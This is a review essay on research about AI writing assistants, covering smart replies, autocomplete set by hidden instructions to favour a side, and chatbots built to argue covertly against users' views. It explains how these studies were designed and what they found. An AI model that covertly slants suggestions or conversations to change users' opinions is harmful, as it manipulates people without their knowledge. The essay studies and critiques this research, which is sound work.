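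Both results can be true because people were poor at spotting smart replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's guesses. Many senders therefore got credit for agreeable replies, such as "Sounds good", that they had only tapped, and some people who had typed every word were suspected of using smart replies.

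Suspicion may lower ratings because a smart reply looks like a lack of effort. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to the AI itself than to the sense that the sender has outsourced personal effort. But in this experiment, someone who found their partner curt or unhelpful might also have decided afterwards that the partner had used smart replies. The researchers randomly assigned smart replies but not suspicion, so their data can't show how much harm suspicion does. To find out, they would have to tell randomly chosen people that their partner was using smart replies.

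In their preprint, Hohenstein and colleagues note that their participants were anonymous strangers who chatted once about an assigned task, on a website not yet suited to phones. Friends might react differently. They know each other's writing, so a stock phrase might stand out more, but they also have years of other evidence about whether the sender cares.

### Email and messaging programs in 2026

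Several companies now offer whole drafts as well as stock phrases. For paying users, Google can add details from earlier emails, such as a flight time or hotel booking code, to Gmail's suggested replies and show which emails they came from. People with free personal accounts get suggested replies only in English and only in the United States, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. In November, Google began extending Help Me Write to all adults with work or school accounts, with the feature on by default (Google, 2026).

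WhatsApp (2026) announced in March that its Writing Help tool could draft a response based on the conversation. Apple offers suggested replies in Mail and a similar feature in Messages. In Mail, choosing a reply produces a draft that the user can refine.

Hohenstein and colleagues did not test drafts like these in their experiments. A reply in the sender's own style may be harder for the recipient to spot, and a longer one can contain facts and promises that "Sounds good" does not. Google Messages is closer to what they tested. It still sends a smart reply as soon as the user taps it, unless the user turns on a "Tap to draft" setting that began rolling out in June, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages finally rolls out a better way to use Smart Replies* (2026).

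## Essays on social media written with a slanted assistant

A sentence suggested while someone is writing an opinion piece can commit them to a position on a public question. Smart replies can make a message warmer but seldom do this. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such suggestions change the opinions people express in their writing and those they report afterwards. Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment's logs for *Reactive Writers*.

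### An assistant with hidden instructions

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw a mock-up of a Reddit page with the question "Is social media good for society?" and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers picked a topic on which people had mixed views but were willing to deliberate. They randomly assigned 507 people to a control group that wrote without help, 508 to an assistant set to favour social media and 491 to an assistant set to oppose it.

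Both assistants ran on GPT-3. About a second and a half after a writer paused, a suggestion began to appear in grey at the cursor, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

Before sending the writer's text to the model, the program added an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The writer never saw this instruction. In early trials, the model's continuations still took the other side when people argued firmly for it, so the researchers had the program insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the assistants offered took the intended side, compared with 62% of their completions of sentences the writer had begun.

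A separate group of 500 people judged the posts. Each judge read 25 sentences and marked whether each sentence argued that social media was good for society, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge read the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

### How far the posts moved

In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and that people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

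In Cornell University's account of the research, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) describes this as people being "twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant". That probably overstates the effect. The judges rated sentences, not paragraphs, and the figures come from a logistic regression, which normally gives ratios of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 28% chance has odds of 28 to 72. Doubling those odds gives a chance of about 44%, whereas doubling the probability would give 56%. For the critical assistant, doubling the odds raises the chance from 38% to about 55%.

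These are still big changes. Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence as +1 if it was favourable to social media, −1 if it was critical and 0 otherwise. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 in the direction of its slant, which is half a standard deviation.

The experiment had no group with an unslanted assistant, so we don't know what a neutral one would have done. Merely having an assistant can't explain the result, though, because the two assistants moved the posts in opposite directions. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) included a neutral group in a smaller experiment with a chatbot. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for an imaginary graduate, based on a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone. Others consulted a chatbot told to consider only experience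 and skills, or one told to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs.

A program then counted the sentences that described the graduate as independent or driven to achieve. Among students who wrote alone, the share of such sentences was 12 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 24 points with the biased chatbot and 3 with the neutral one. The biased instructions therefore widened the gap, since a chatbot without them did not. But each average comes from only about 20 essays, so the apparent benefit of the neutral chatbot could be due to chance.

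### Whether people were just finishing quickly

People paid a fixed sum for a short task have a reason to accept whatever text appears, and some of Jakesch and colleagues' participants probably did. One in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant, but one in four accepted none of its suggestions. On average, participants typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, mixed their own words with the assistant's in 25%, and took 11.5% wholly from the assistant.

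The effect was larger among people who wrote fast. Those who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38 on the two-point scale, while those who took four to six minutes differed by 0.20. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience accounts for only part of the effect. That seems right, but people chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have cared more about the question or held firmer opinions. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much less the assistant would have influenced the fast writers if they had slowed down.

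Writers in the control group tended to open with the benefits of social media and end with its harms. Those with a slanted assistant followed the same pattern, but their essays were slightly more positive or negative throughout, depending on the assistant's slant. This difference was present from the first sentence and stayed about the same size to the last. If the assistant's arguments had persuaded writers one by one, the difference should have grown as they wrote.

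### The survey afterwards, and what writers noticed

After writing, everyone answered a survey that asked whether, overall, social media was good for society. In the control group, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant. Treating the answers as a numerical scale, Jakesch and colleagues found a shift of 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 in the opposite direction with the critical one. Both shifts in reported opinion were less than half the size of the shift in the posts.

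Participants took the survey minutes after the task, and it covered one topic. According to Waldron, the researchers repeated the experiment with a second topic and again found that participants were swayed. The same group later ran two more attitude experiments, with over 2,500 people in total, on issues such as the death penalty (Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

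Few participants complained of bias. When the assistant's slant matched their view, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When it opposed their view, 30% disagreed and more than half agreed. But the question combined balance and reasonableness, so anyone who thought a suggestion about cyberbullying was one-sided but reasonable would have had no way to say so.

Participants also tended to deny that the assistant had affected them. Only 34% of those who shared its view, and about 20% of those who didn't, agreed that it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Jakesch and colleagues take this as evidence that people were often unaware of the influence. Some surely were, but we can't tell from the experiment which denials were mistaken. Others may have been right, since an average shift doesn't mean that everyone shifted, and a quarter of the participants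 had accepted no text.

### How one writer used the suggestions

The averages don't show how a writer comes to adopt a suggestion's idea. To find out, Bhat and colleagues had their 19 interviewees write on the same question with a slanted assistant, then immediately played each session back to them. The replay showed the text, cursor movements and suggestions as they had appeared. The interviewer paused it at key moments and asked what the writer had been thinking. People can still make up reasons afterwards, but the recording gives them specific events to explain.

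Bhat and colleagues used the interviews to build a model of what they call reactive writing. In this model, a suggestion first captures the writer's attention, the writer then includes it if they agree with it, and finally they make it personal. One participant, P7, went through all three steps.

P7, who used social media to find people with shared interests, planned to write about hobbies and "broad philosophical debates". As they started typing, the assistant produced text that was "along the lines of what I was thinking", and P7 stopped composing their own sentence to read the assistant's.

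P7 accepted two suggested sentences that they described as rather generic. P7 said these "weren't things that I would have written myself specifically", but that they didn't contradict what P7 was going to say. That is a much weaker requirement than saying what P7 meant. P7 rejected another suggestion, which they called fine, because they preferred to put the point in their own way.

P7 then edited the accepted text. They expanded the claim that social media connects people from all over the world, drawing on their own experience to explain how it does so and why they thought so. They also cut "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the positives outweighed the negatives. Bhat and colleagues see this as a move to a more qualified position, but the remaining words, "social media is good for society", don't express P7's doubt.

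Asked whether the assistant had influenced them, P7 didn't think so, because they had chosen not to use some of its suggestions.

P7's final essay included a personal story, but the story now supported a general claim that the assistant had supplied. With heavier use of AI, other kinds of argument may replace personal material. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who relied heavily on a language model used statistics and expert opinion more often than essays written without one, which more often argued from personal experience. People who rely that heavily on AI may also prefer different kinds of argument from those who don't.

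### A third of the text, a fourteenth of the time

For their statistical analysis, Bhat and colleagues reused the 1,506 sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded. They removed incomplete records and people with unusually long or short sessions or pauses, which left 1,291 sessions, 462 of them from the control group.

People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, but they spent only about 7.5% less time on the essay than the control group (about 249 seconds compared with 269). If reading and judging suggestions took no time, the saving might have been something like a third. The median writer with an assistant took about 25% of their words from it and finished about 10% sooner than the median writer without one, so the averages don't seem to be the result of a few people accepting nearly everything.

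The missing time fits the first step of the model, since people were reading and judging suggestions when they could have been typing. It also makes it harder to argue that they sensibly gave up a little precision to save a lot of work when they accepted the assistant's sentences, because most of them did not save much work. They may have expected to, though. Several interviewees said that judging a ready-made sentence took less effort than writing one, which could be true even if it took no less time.

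### From odds to probabilities

Bhat and colleagues used language models to help sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness, news and global connection. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the finished essays.

They then compared cases where a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic with cases where the writer had seen none. Seeing a suggestion multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. For text that people typed themselves, the multiplier was the 1.65 mentioned earlier.

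Neither figure means that a topic became that many times more probable. Suppose that, without a suggestion, a writer has a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness. This 20% is only an illustration, and the calculation goes:

odds without a suggestion = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

any text on the topic: 0.25 × 3.97 ≈ 0.99, and 0.99 ÷ 1.99 ≈ 50%

self-typed text on the topic: 0.25 × 1.65 ≈ 0.41, and 0.41 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 29%

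Both lines can start from 20%, because writers who have seen no suggestion about loneliness can only mention it by typing. Out of 100 writers who see one, about 50 would mention loneliness in their essays. Of those, 29 would type at least some of what they say about it, and the other 21 would mention it only in suggested words they accepted.

### Does the suggestion lead the writer, or the writer the suggestion?

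Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned people to a favourable or a critical assistant, but didn't randomize who saw a suggestion about loneliness. Those figures therefore don't establish that showing 100 people a sentence about loneliness would cause 30 more of them to write about it.

Writers certainly had some influence on the assistant's suggestions. The drop from 86% to 62% in on-message suggestions shows how much difference a half-written sentence made. P7, for example, meant to write about meeting like-minded people, began typing, and saw a suggestion along the same lines. In the logs, a case like this looks the same as one in which the assistant introduced the idea.

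Another problem is that some topics are more obvious than others, to language models as well as to people. This would be a problem even if the model ignored what people typed. Suppose that suggestions have no influence on a group of 100 writers, and that 40 of them write about friends and 10 about algorithms. Suppose the assistant also brings up friends more often than algorithms.

| Topic | Writers who saw a suggestion | Of these, wrote about it | Writers who saw none | Of these, wrote about it |
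|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 60 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| Algorithms | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Both topics together | 80 | 26 | 120 | 24 |

Within each topic, people who saw a suggestion were no more likely to write about it. When the topics are combined, the odds of writing about a topic are 26 to 54 with a suggestion and 24 to 96 without, a ratio of 1.9. That is higher than 1.65, even though no suggestion changed what anyone wrote. The formula that Bhat and colleagues give for their own calculation includes only whether a person saw a suggestion on the topic and whether they wrote about it. It includes no adjustment for how common each topic is or for essay length, although people who write more have more chances both to see suggestions and to cover topics.

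The link may still be real. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups avoids these problems and shows that the assistants changed what the essays were about. People with the critical assistant gave more space than the control group to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one gave more to global connection and to friends and family. Several interviewees also described ideas that came from the assistant. P16 said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own.

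Even the comparison between groups can't fully separate the effect of topic from the effect of opinion, because the assistants differed in both. A critical assistant might turn a writer against social media, and the writer might then think of addiction unprompted, as critics of social media tend to do. To isolate the effect of a topic, researchers have to choose in advance which topic the suggestions will favour, preferably one that carries no opinion. Baumler and Daumé did something similar when they randomly varied whether the keyboard suggested a man or a woman in each story.

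### Introductions with the topics set in advance

In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a site for renting out rooms. Each person was randomly given one of three assistants that suggested ways to complete their sentences. The assistants were versions of GPT-2, an older and weaker model than GPT-3, that the researchers had trained on sentences from real Airbnb hosts. They trained one on sentences about hobbies and interests, another on work and education, and the third on hosting and guests.

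Eight people saw no suggestions because of a technical fault, which left 192 participants. The table gives the average number of words people wrote on each subject in their introductions. The introductions averaged about 114 words.

| Words about | Assistant favoured interests | Assistant favoured work | Assistant favoured hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
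| Hosting and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People with the interests assistant wrote about 12 more words, roughly a tenth of an introduction, on their hobbies than people with the work assistant. The work assistant had a similar effect on how much people said about their jobs and studies. People with the hosting assistant wrote only three more words about hosting than people with the interests assistant. Poddar and colleagues think there was little room for an increase, since someone introducing themselves to guests will talk about hosting anyway.

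The link here can't be attributed to the writers, because the topics the assistant favoured were chosen at random before anyone began typing. Each suggestion still depended on the writer's text, but the difference between the groups did not start with the writers. Liking to hike is also not an opinion that could have led people to write about the topic.

Poddar and colleagues also ask whether the assistant only added words that people accepted or gave them ideas for what to type. After adjusting for the number of accepted words, they found that the interests group still wrote about 10 more words on their hobbies than the work group. They conclude that displaying a suggestion was enough to influence people. This is plausible and agrees with what Bhat and colleagues' interviewees described, but the adjustment is a weak test. Participants chose how much text to accept after seeing the suggestions,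 so people who accepted little may have differed between groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

The experiment also had no group that wrote without suggestions, and neither did the study of restaurant reviews written on slanted keyboards. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic knew which assistant each person had used. Their agreement was high, at 88%, but a shared expectation could have influenced them both. Repeating the experiment with a control group, and with coders who don't know which assistant each person used, would be cheap and worthwhile.

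Most of these people presumably had both hobbies and a job or a course of study, so the assistant changed which true things they mentioned without necessarily making anyone say anything false. A guest would get a different impression of the same host from a profile that mentions hiking than from one that mentions teaching chemistry.

### Why writers felt in control

Nearly everyone Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in charge of their text. One participant, P2, noticed that they had moved away from their initial neutral position but didn't mind, because they believed they could undo anything they disagreed with. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of social media essays, similarly told Waldron that writing with an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

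This feeling has a basis, because an inline suggestion adds nothing to the text until the writer accepts it. Participants in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) considered being able to accept, reject or modify suggestions essential to their sense of agency, and they disliked tools that inserted text directly.

Writers control which suggestions they accept, but they can approve every sentence and still end up with an essay they didn't intend. P15 had planned to write mostly about the positives of social media. The assistant kept suggesting harms, such as fake news and harassment, and P15 accepted them because "they weren't wrong". P15 could check each claim but not the selection, because a critical assistant rarely suggests benefits to weigh against the harms. Checking also became less careful over time. P1 and P2 both said that after several good suggestions, they began pressing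 tab before reading to the end.

These findings may not apply to current products, which use far better models and don't have hidden instructions to attack social media. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek without any such slant. Their set-up also differed because the AI drafted a whole paragraph. In the main study, 1,501 people in Britain first wrote their own paragraph on each of three political proposals. One of the models then drafted another, based on the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers had to edit the draft until it reflected their opinion.

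Participants changed the draft only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. This was probably not laziness, since they had already done the writing, and in about half of those cases they said the AI's version expressed their opinion better.

Readers who didn't know which paragraph was which rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI's version. They also found the writers more confident and better informed. This design comes unusually close to comparing what a person writes with AI to what they would have written without it. It doesn't show which version was closer to what the writer believed, since someone who writes haltingly may understate a strong opinion, and the AI's draft may correct that. Still, most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme.

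The more the writer supplied, the less the AI's version differed from the writer's own. Averaged over 20 qualities that readers rated, the difference was 10.5 points when the model had only a number, 10.2 with bullet points, and about 5 or 6 with the full paragraph.

In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version, but they edited no more often than people without a warning and chose the AI's paragraph about as often. The distortion did shrink when the researchers used a scoring model to select drafts that stayed closer to the writer's position, but writers were then less willing to accept the drafts.

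## Whether slanted suggestions also change the writer's attitudes

The researchers who found a shift in opinion after the social media essays followed up with two preregistered experiments on other issues. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, led the work, which appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) described both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* and interviewed Williams-Ceci about them.

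### Writing with the assistant or reading its arguments

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. A control group wrote alone. A second group saw inline suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the purpose harder to guess.

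The suggestions were about 24 words long, enough to state a position and give a reason for it. In an example Science News gives from the second experiment, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

According to Dolan, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. That average shift could mean that about half of them moved one step, such as from "not sure" to the next answer, or that a few changed their minds completely.

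The control group also wrote an essay, so the act of writing can't explain the difference. The assistant also shifted opinions more than the list did, so the effect can't be entirely due to people reading arguments for testing and finding them convincing, as they might with a leaflet.

But the list differed from the suggestions in other ways. People read it once, before writing, and could skim it. The suggestions kept appearing as people wrote, continued their sentences, and were fresher in memory when the survey began. A closer comparison would show the third group the same suggestions at the same moments, but in a side panel that didn't let them insert the text.

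Chatbots also persuade people more than fixed text does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a static AI-written message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which an inline assistant cannot, so its advantage over fixed text may have a different cause from the inline assistant's.

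### Opinions recorded weeks earlier

For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas). The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others.

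Dolan reports that people with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not move. The earlier answers make this comparison more precise than in the first experiment, because they account for people's very different starting points. The second experiment also shows that the effect extends beyond standardised testing, a subject on which many people may never have formed a firm view.

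About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### People who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, around 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its text, and their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". If so, a writer could not avoid the influence just by rejecting the suggestions.

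However, the researchers randomly assigned who had an assistant, while participants chose for themselves whether to refuse its suggestions. Nobody knows which members of the control group would also have refused, so comparing the refusers with the whole control group can overestimate or underestimate the assistant's effect on them.

Suppose the control group averages 3.0 on the question about testing. If the participants who refused the suggestions are mostly supporters of testing with their own arguments, they might have averaged 3.4 without an assistant. They would then appear to have shifted by 0.4 even if the suggestions had no effect on them. If they are mostly opponents who dislike what the assistant offers, they might have averaged 2.6 without it, and a real shift of 0.4 would be hidden because it would bring them to the control group's average.

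The second possibility seems more likely, since disagreement is an obvious reason to refuse a suggestion. In that case, the true effect on refusers would be larger than it looks. The opinions recorded in the second experiment could help researchers compare refusers with control participants who gave the same answer weeks earlier. But refusers may also differ in how much they know or how much they like to write.

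Even if people who refused the suggestions really did change their opinions, that wouldn't prove that seeing the suggestions was enough to cause the change. People sometimes write about the subject of a suggestion they have rejected, as one of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees did. The refusers' essays may therefore have shifted too, and writing them may have changed their opinions.

### Three explanations for the shift

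Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism, but named three candidates. Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about fracking has just finished an essay that mostly attacks it, written with the assistant's help.

The first possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. The writer can't undo having written an essay harsher than her opinion, so she may make her opinion harsher to match.

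Self-perception theory holds that people partly work out what they think by observing what they do, as an onlooker would. A writer who sees that she has written a page against fracking concludes that she must be against it, and she need not feel any discomfort to do so.

The third possible explanation is biased scanning. To answer the survey's opinion question, the writer searches her memory for reasons on each side, and the ones the assistant supplied come to mind first.

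These explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should reduce the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | People whose essay contradicts their earlier opinion | A good excuse for the essay, such as an instruction to argue that side |
| Self-perception | People with no settled opinion beforehand | A reminder of the answer they gave weeks earlier |
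| Biased scanning | People who remember the assistant's arguments best | Listing arguments for the other side before the survey |

Researchers could also show the assistant's sentences to people who write nothing about the issue. Dissonance and self-perception depend on having written an essay, so a shift in that group would have to come from biased scanning or ordinary persuasion. A second survey a month later would also help distinguish these explanations, because the effect of biased scanning should fade as people forget the arguments, while someone who has decided that she opposes fracking may go on opposing it.

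More than one mechanism could be at work, because the existing results point in different directions. If the shift among people who refused the suggestions is real and their essays didn't change, it fits biased scanning best. But the list also exposed people to the assistant's arguments and had a weaker effect, perhaps because they had read it earlier.

### Evaluations of a job candidate

These experiments measured opinions on public issues, which most participants had probably heard argued before. People may be easier to influence when judging someone they have only just read about. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested this at the University of Chicago with 672 people recruited through Prolific.

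Participants read the résumés of Jennifer and John, two equally qualified applicants for a financial analyst job. The researchers then took the résumés away and asked participants to write an evaluation of about 150 words on each applicant. Participants could press the tab key to see short phrases suggested by GPT-4o. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times but didn't have to accept any.

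The suggestions about John were always neutral, but those about Jennifer depended on the group. One group saw neutral phrases, such as "learns from feedback". A second saw phrases about warmth, such as "empathetic and caring", and a third saw phrases about competence, such as "decisive under pressure". When a participant began a critical sentence, the suggestion was critical too, such as "hesitant to take the lead" in the warmth group or "takes charge too much" in the competence group.

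Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer, and the accepted text made up 39% of the words in their evaluations of her. As intended, one group's evaluations contained more words about warmth and the other's contained more about competence.

The suggestions also changed writers' judgements of Jennifer, most clearly on warmth. On a seven-point scale comparing the two applicants, the competence phrases lowered her warmth rating by 0.39 relative to the neutral phrases, and the warmth phrases raised it by 0.35. Of the roughly 223 people in each group, 126 in the competence group said they would enjoy working with her more than with John, compared with 149 in the neutral group and 158 in the warmth group. In the competence group, 98 people trusted her to lead a difficult project, compared with 75 in the warmth group, but the competence group did not differ reliably from the neutral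 group.

Participants also recommended a starting salary for each applicant.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Average offer to Jennifer | Average offer to John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the competence phrases eliminated the salary gap doesn't follow from their results. They based it on the gap being statistically significant in the other two groups but not in the competence group, which doesn't establish that the gaps differ between groups. The gap was $356 in the competence group and $984 in the neutral group, a difference of $628. The published test results imply a standard error of about $450 for that difference, so chance could easily have produced it. Half of the narrowing also came from John, whose average offer was $314 lower in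 the competence group than in the neutral group although his suggestions were the same.

Hiring choices barely differed between the groups. In the competence group, 44% chose Jennifer, compared with 41% in the neutral group and 39% in the warmth group, and these differences are well within the range of chance.

The effect on the ratings is more convincing, but it may not be a change of attitude in the usual sense. Participants rated the applicants with their own evaluations displayed at the top of the page and no résumé to check them against. Someone who had accepted the suggestion "empathetic and caring" could read it back and rate Jennifer accordingly. This resembles self-perception, except that the writer is looking up a fact about another person.

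Some suggestions also added information that wasn't in Jennifer's résumé, such as a phrase in the competence group that described her as "competitive in case competitions". A participant working from memory might have taken this as a reminder of the résumé. The researchers could have tested whether impressions of Jennifer had really changed by hiding the evaluations and showing the résumés again during the ratings.

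Liu and colleagues also checked whether people who saw or accepted more suggestions made different decisions about Jennifer's salary or hiring, and found no consistent link. They note that this fits the idea that seeing the phrases is enough to influence decisions. But participants chose how many suggestions to accept, so this evidence has the same weakness as the shift among people who refused the slanted assistant's text.

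In the experiment where students wrote career plans for imaginary graduates, the chatbot's bias affected the advice as well as the descriptions. Hossain and colleagues found that 71% of students who had consulted the biased chatbot recommended an occupation that matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender, compared with 45% of those who wrote alone and 39% of those who consulted the neutral chatbot. But the recommendation was part of the essay, so this is evidence of content shift. The students might have given different advice if asked privately.

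### Why the warnings did not work

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. They expected the warnings to help, partly because similar ones have had some success against misinformation. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

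Warnings about misinformation usually concern false claims, which readers can discard once they know about them, but many of the assistant's arguments were not false. The claim that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment is a serious legal argument, and a writer warned about bias may still find it a good one. To correct for the assistant's influence, writers would also have to know how much it had changed their views, and most participants didn't think it had changed them at all.

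The failure of the warnings slightly favours biased scanning over the other two explanations. A warning gives writers an excuse for a one-sided essay, which should ease dissonance, and a reason not to treat the essay as a guide to their own opinion, but it doesn't remove the arguments from memory. However, writers who believed that the assistant hadn't influenced them would have had no use for the excuse, so the warning may not have eased their dissonance.

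The warnings may have helped slightly. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warnings had not "made any dent" in the shift, but also, more cautiously, that they "didn't reliably reduce" it. If the 1,097 participants were divided evenly among four groups (no assistant, assistant only, warning before, and explanation after) and the changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. A warning that removed a quarter of a half-point shift, or about 0.12 points, could easily have gone unnoticed.

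Röttger and colleagues also warned people about AI-drafted paragraphs, but the warnings did not lead them to edit the paragraphs more often. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Players who knew that the praise was unrelated to how well they had played still rated their performance higher than players who received generic feedback did.

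Teaching people a little about AI may work better than warning them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports the effect described in its title. Williams-Ceci wonders whether writers need to see the warning beside each biased suggestion, while they decide what to do with it. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

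### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. The closest evidence comes from a study of chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of writing with a slanted assistant faded at the same rate, a half-point shift would shrink to about 0.2 points. But the people in that study discussed the issue with a chatbot that openly argued for one side, and they may have remembered more of it than people who write with a slanted assistant would.

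Repeated exposure could make up for fading, or people could learn to ignore a familiar slant. The longest relevant test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), although it involved a chatbot instead of a writing assistant. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation openly aimed at persuading them.

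Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

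The shift in the writing experiments was much closer to the open conversation's than to the covert chatbot's. Answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't have a standard deviation of more than about 2 points. A shift of nearly half a point is therefore at least 0.2 standard deviations, around six times the covert chatbot's effect. The covert chatbot also always opposed the user's view, so every user had room to move towards it, whereas the writing assistant took a fixed side on each topic and some writers already agreed with it.

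One reason for the difference is probably how often the subject came up. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told every participant to write about a particular issue while the assistant offered arguments throughout. Velez and colleagues let people use the chatbot for whatever they wanted, and many people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, and each of those users moved by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as after the open conversation, the average across all users would be 0.036, almost exactly what Velez and colleagues found. The same average could also arise if the policy came up for everyone and the arguments hardly worked. A slanted assistant would influence someone who does write about politics with it much more in the first case than in the second.

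Chatbot users also read replies that are plainly someone else's, while writers build an argument under their own name. If dissonance or self-perception causes the shift, the chatbot should have less effect, because its users haven't written anything they need to reconcile with their opinions. Timing matters too, since the writers answered their survey soon after the essay, while the effect of an argument from the chatbot's first week had to last for most of two months to be detected.

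To find out which of these differences matters, researchers could put a slanted inline assistant into people's own email programs for eight weeks, let them write what they liked, and record how often the chosen issue came up.

Small shifts could still matter if enough people use the same tool. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election. At the rate Velez and colleagues found, about two million people there would have to use a covertly slanted chatbot for 20,000 of them to change their answers to a policy question, and not all of those 20,000 would change their vote.

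## Indian and American writers using an ordinary assistant

Most writing assistants have no hidden instructions to take a side, but their suggestions may still change what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

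The researchers randomly assigned 65 people to write with inline suggestions from GPT-4o and 53 to write without them. They gave the model the topic and a ten-word limit, and did not mention culture. In an early trial, adding an instruction to give American suggestions made little difference. Either way, the model offered Western suggestions by default and switched to Indian ones once the writer's own text indicated an Indian context. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and always Christmas for a festival.

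| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, average per task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the text that came from the assistant | 53% | 42% |
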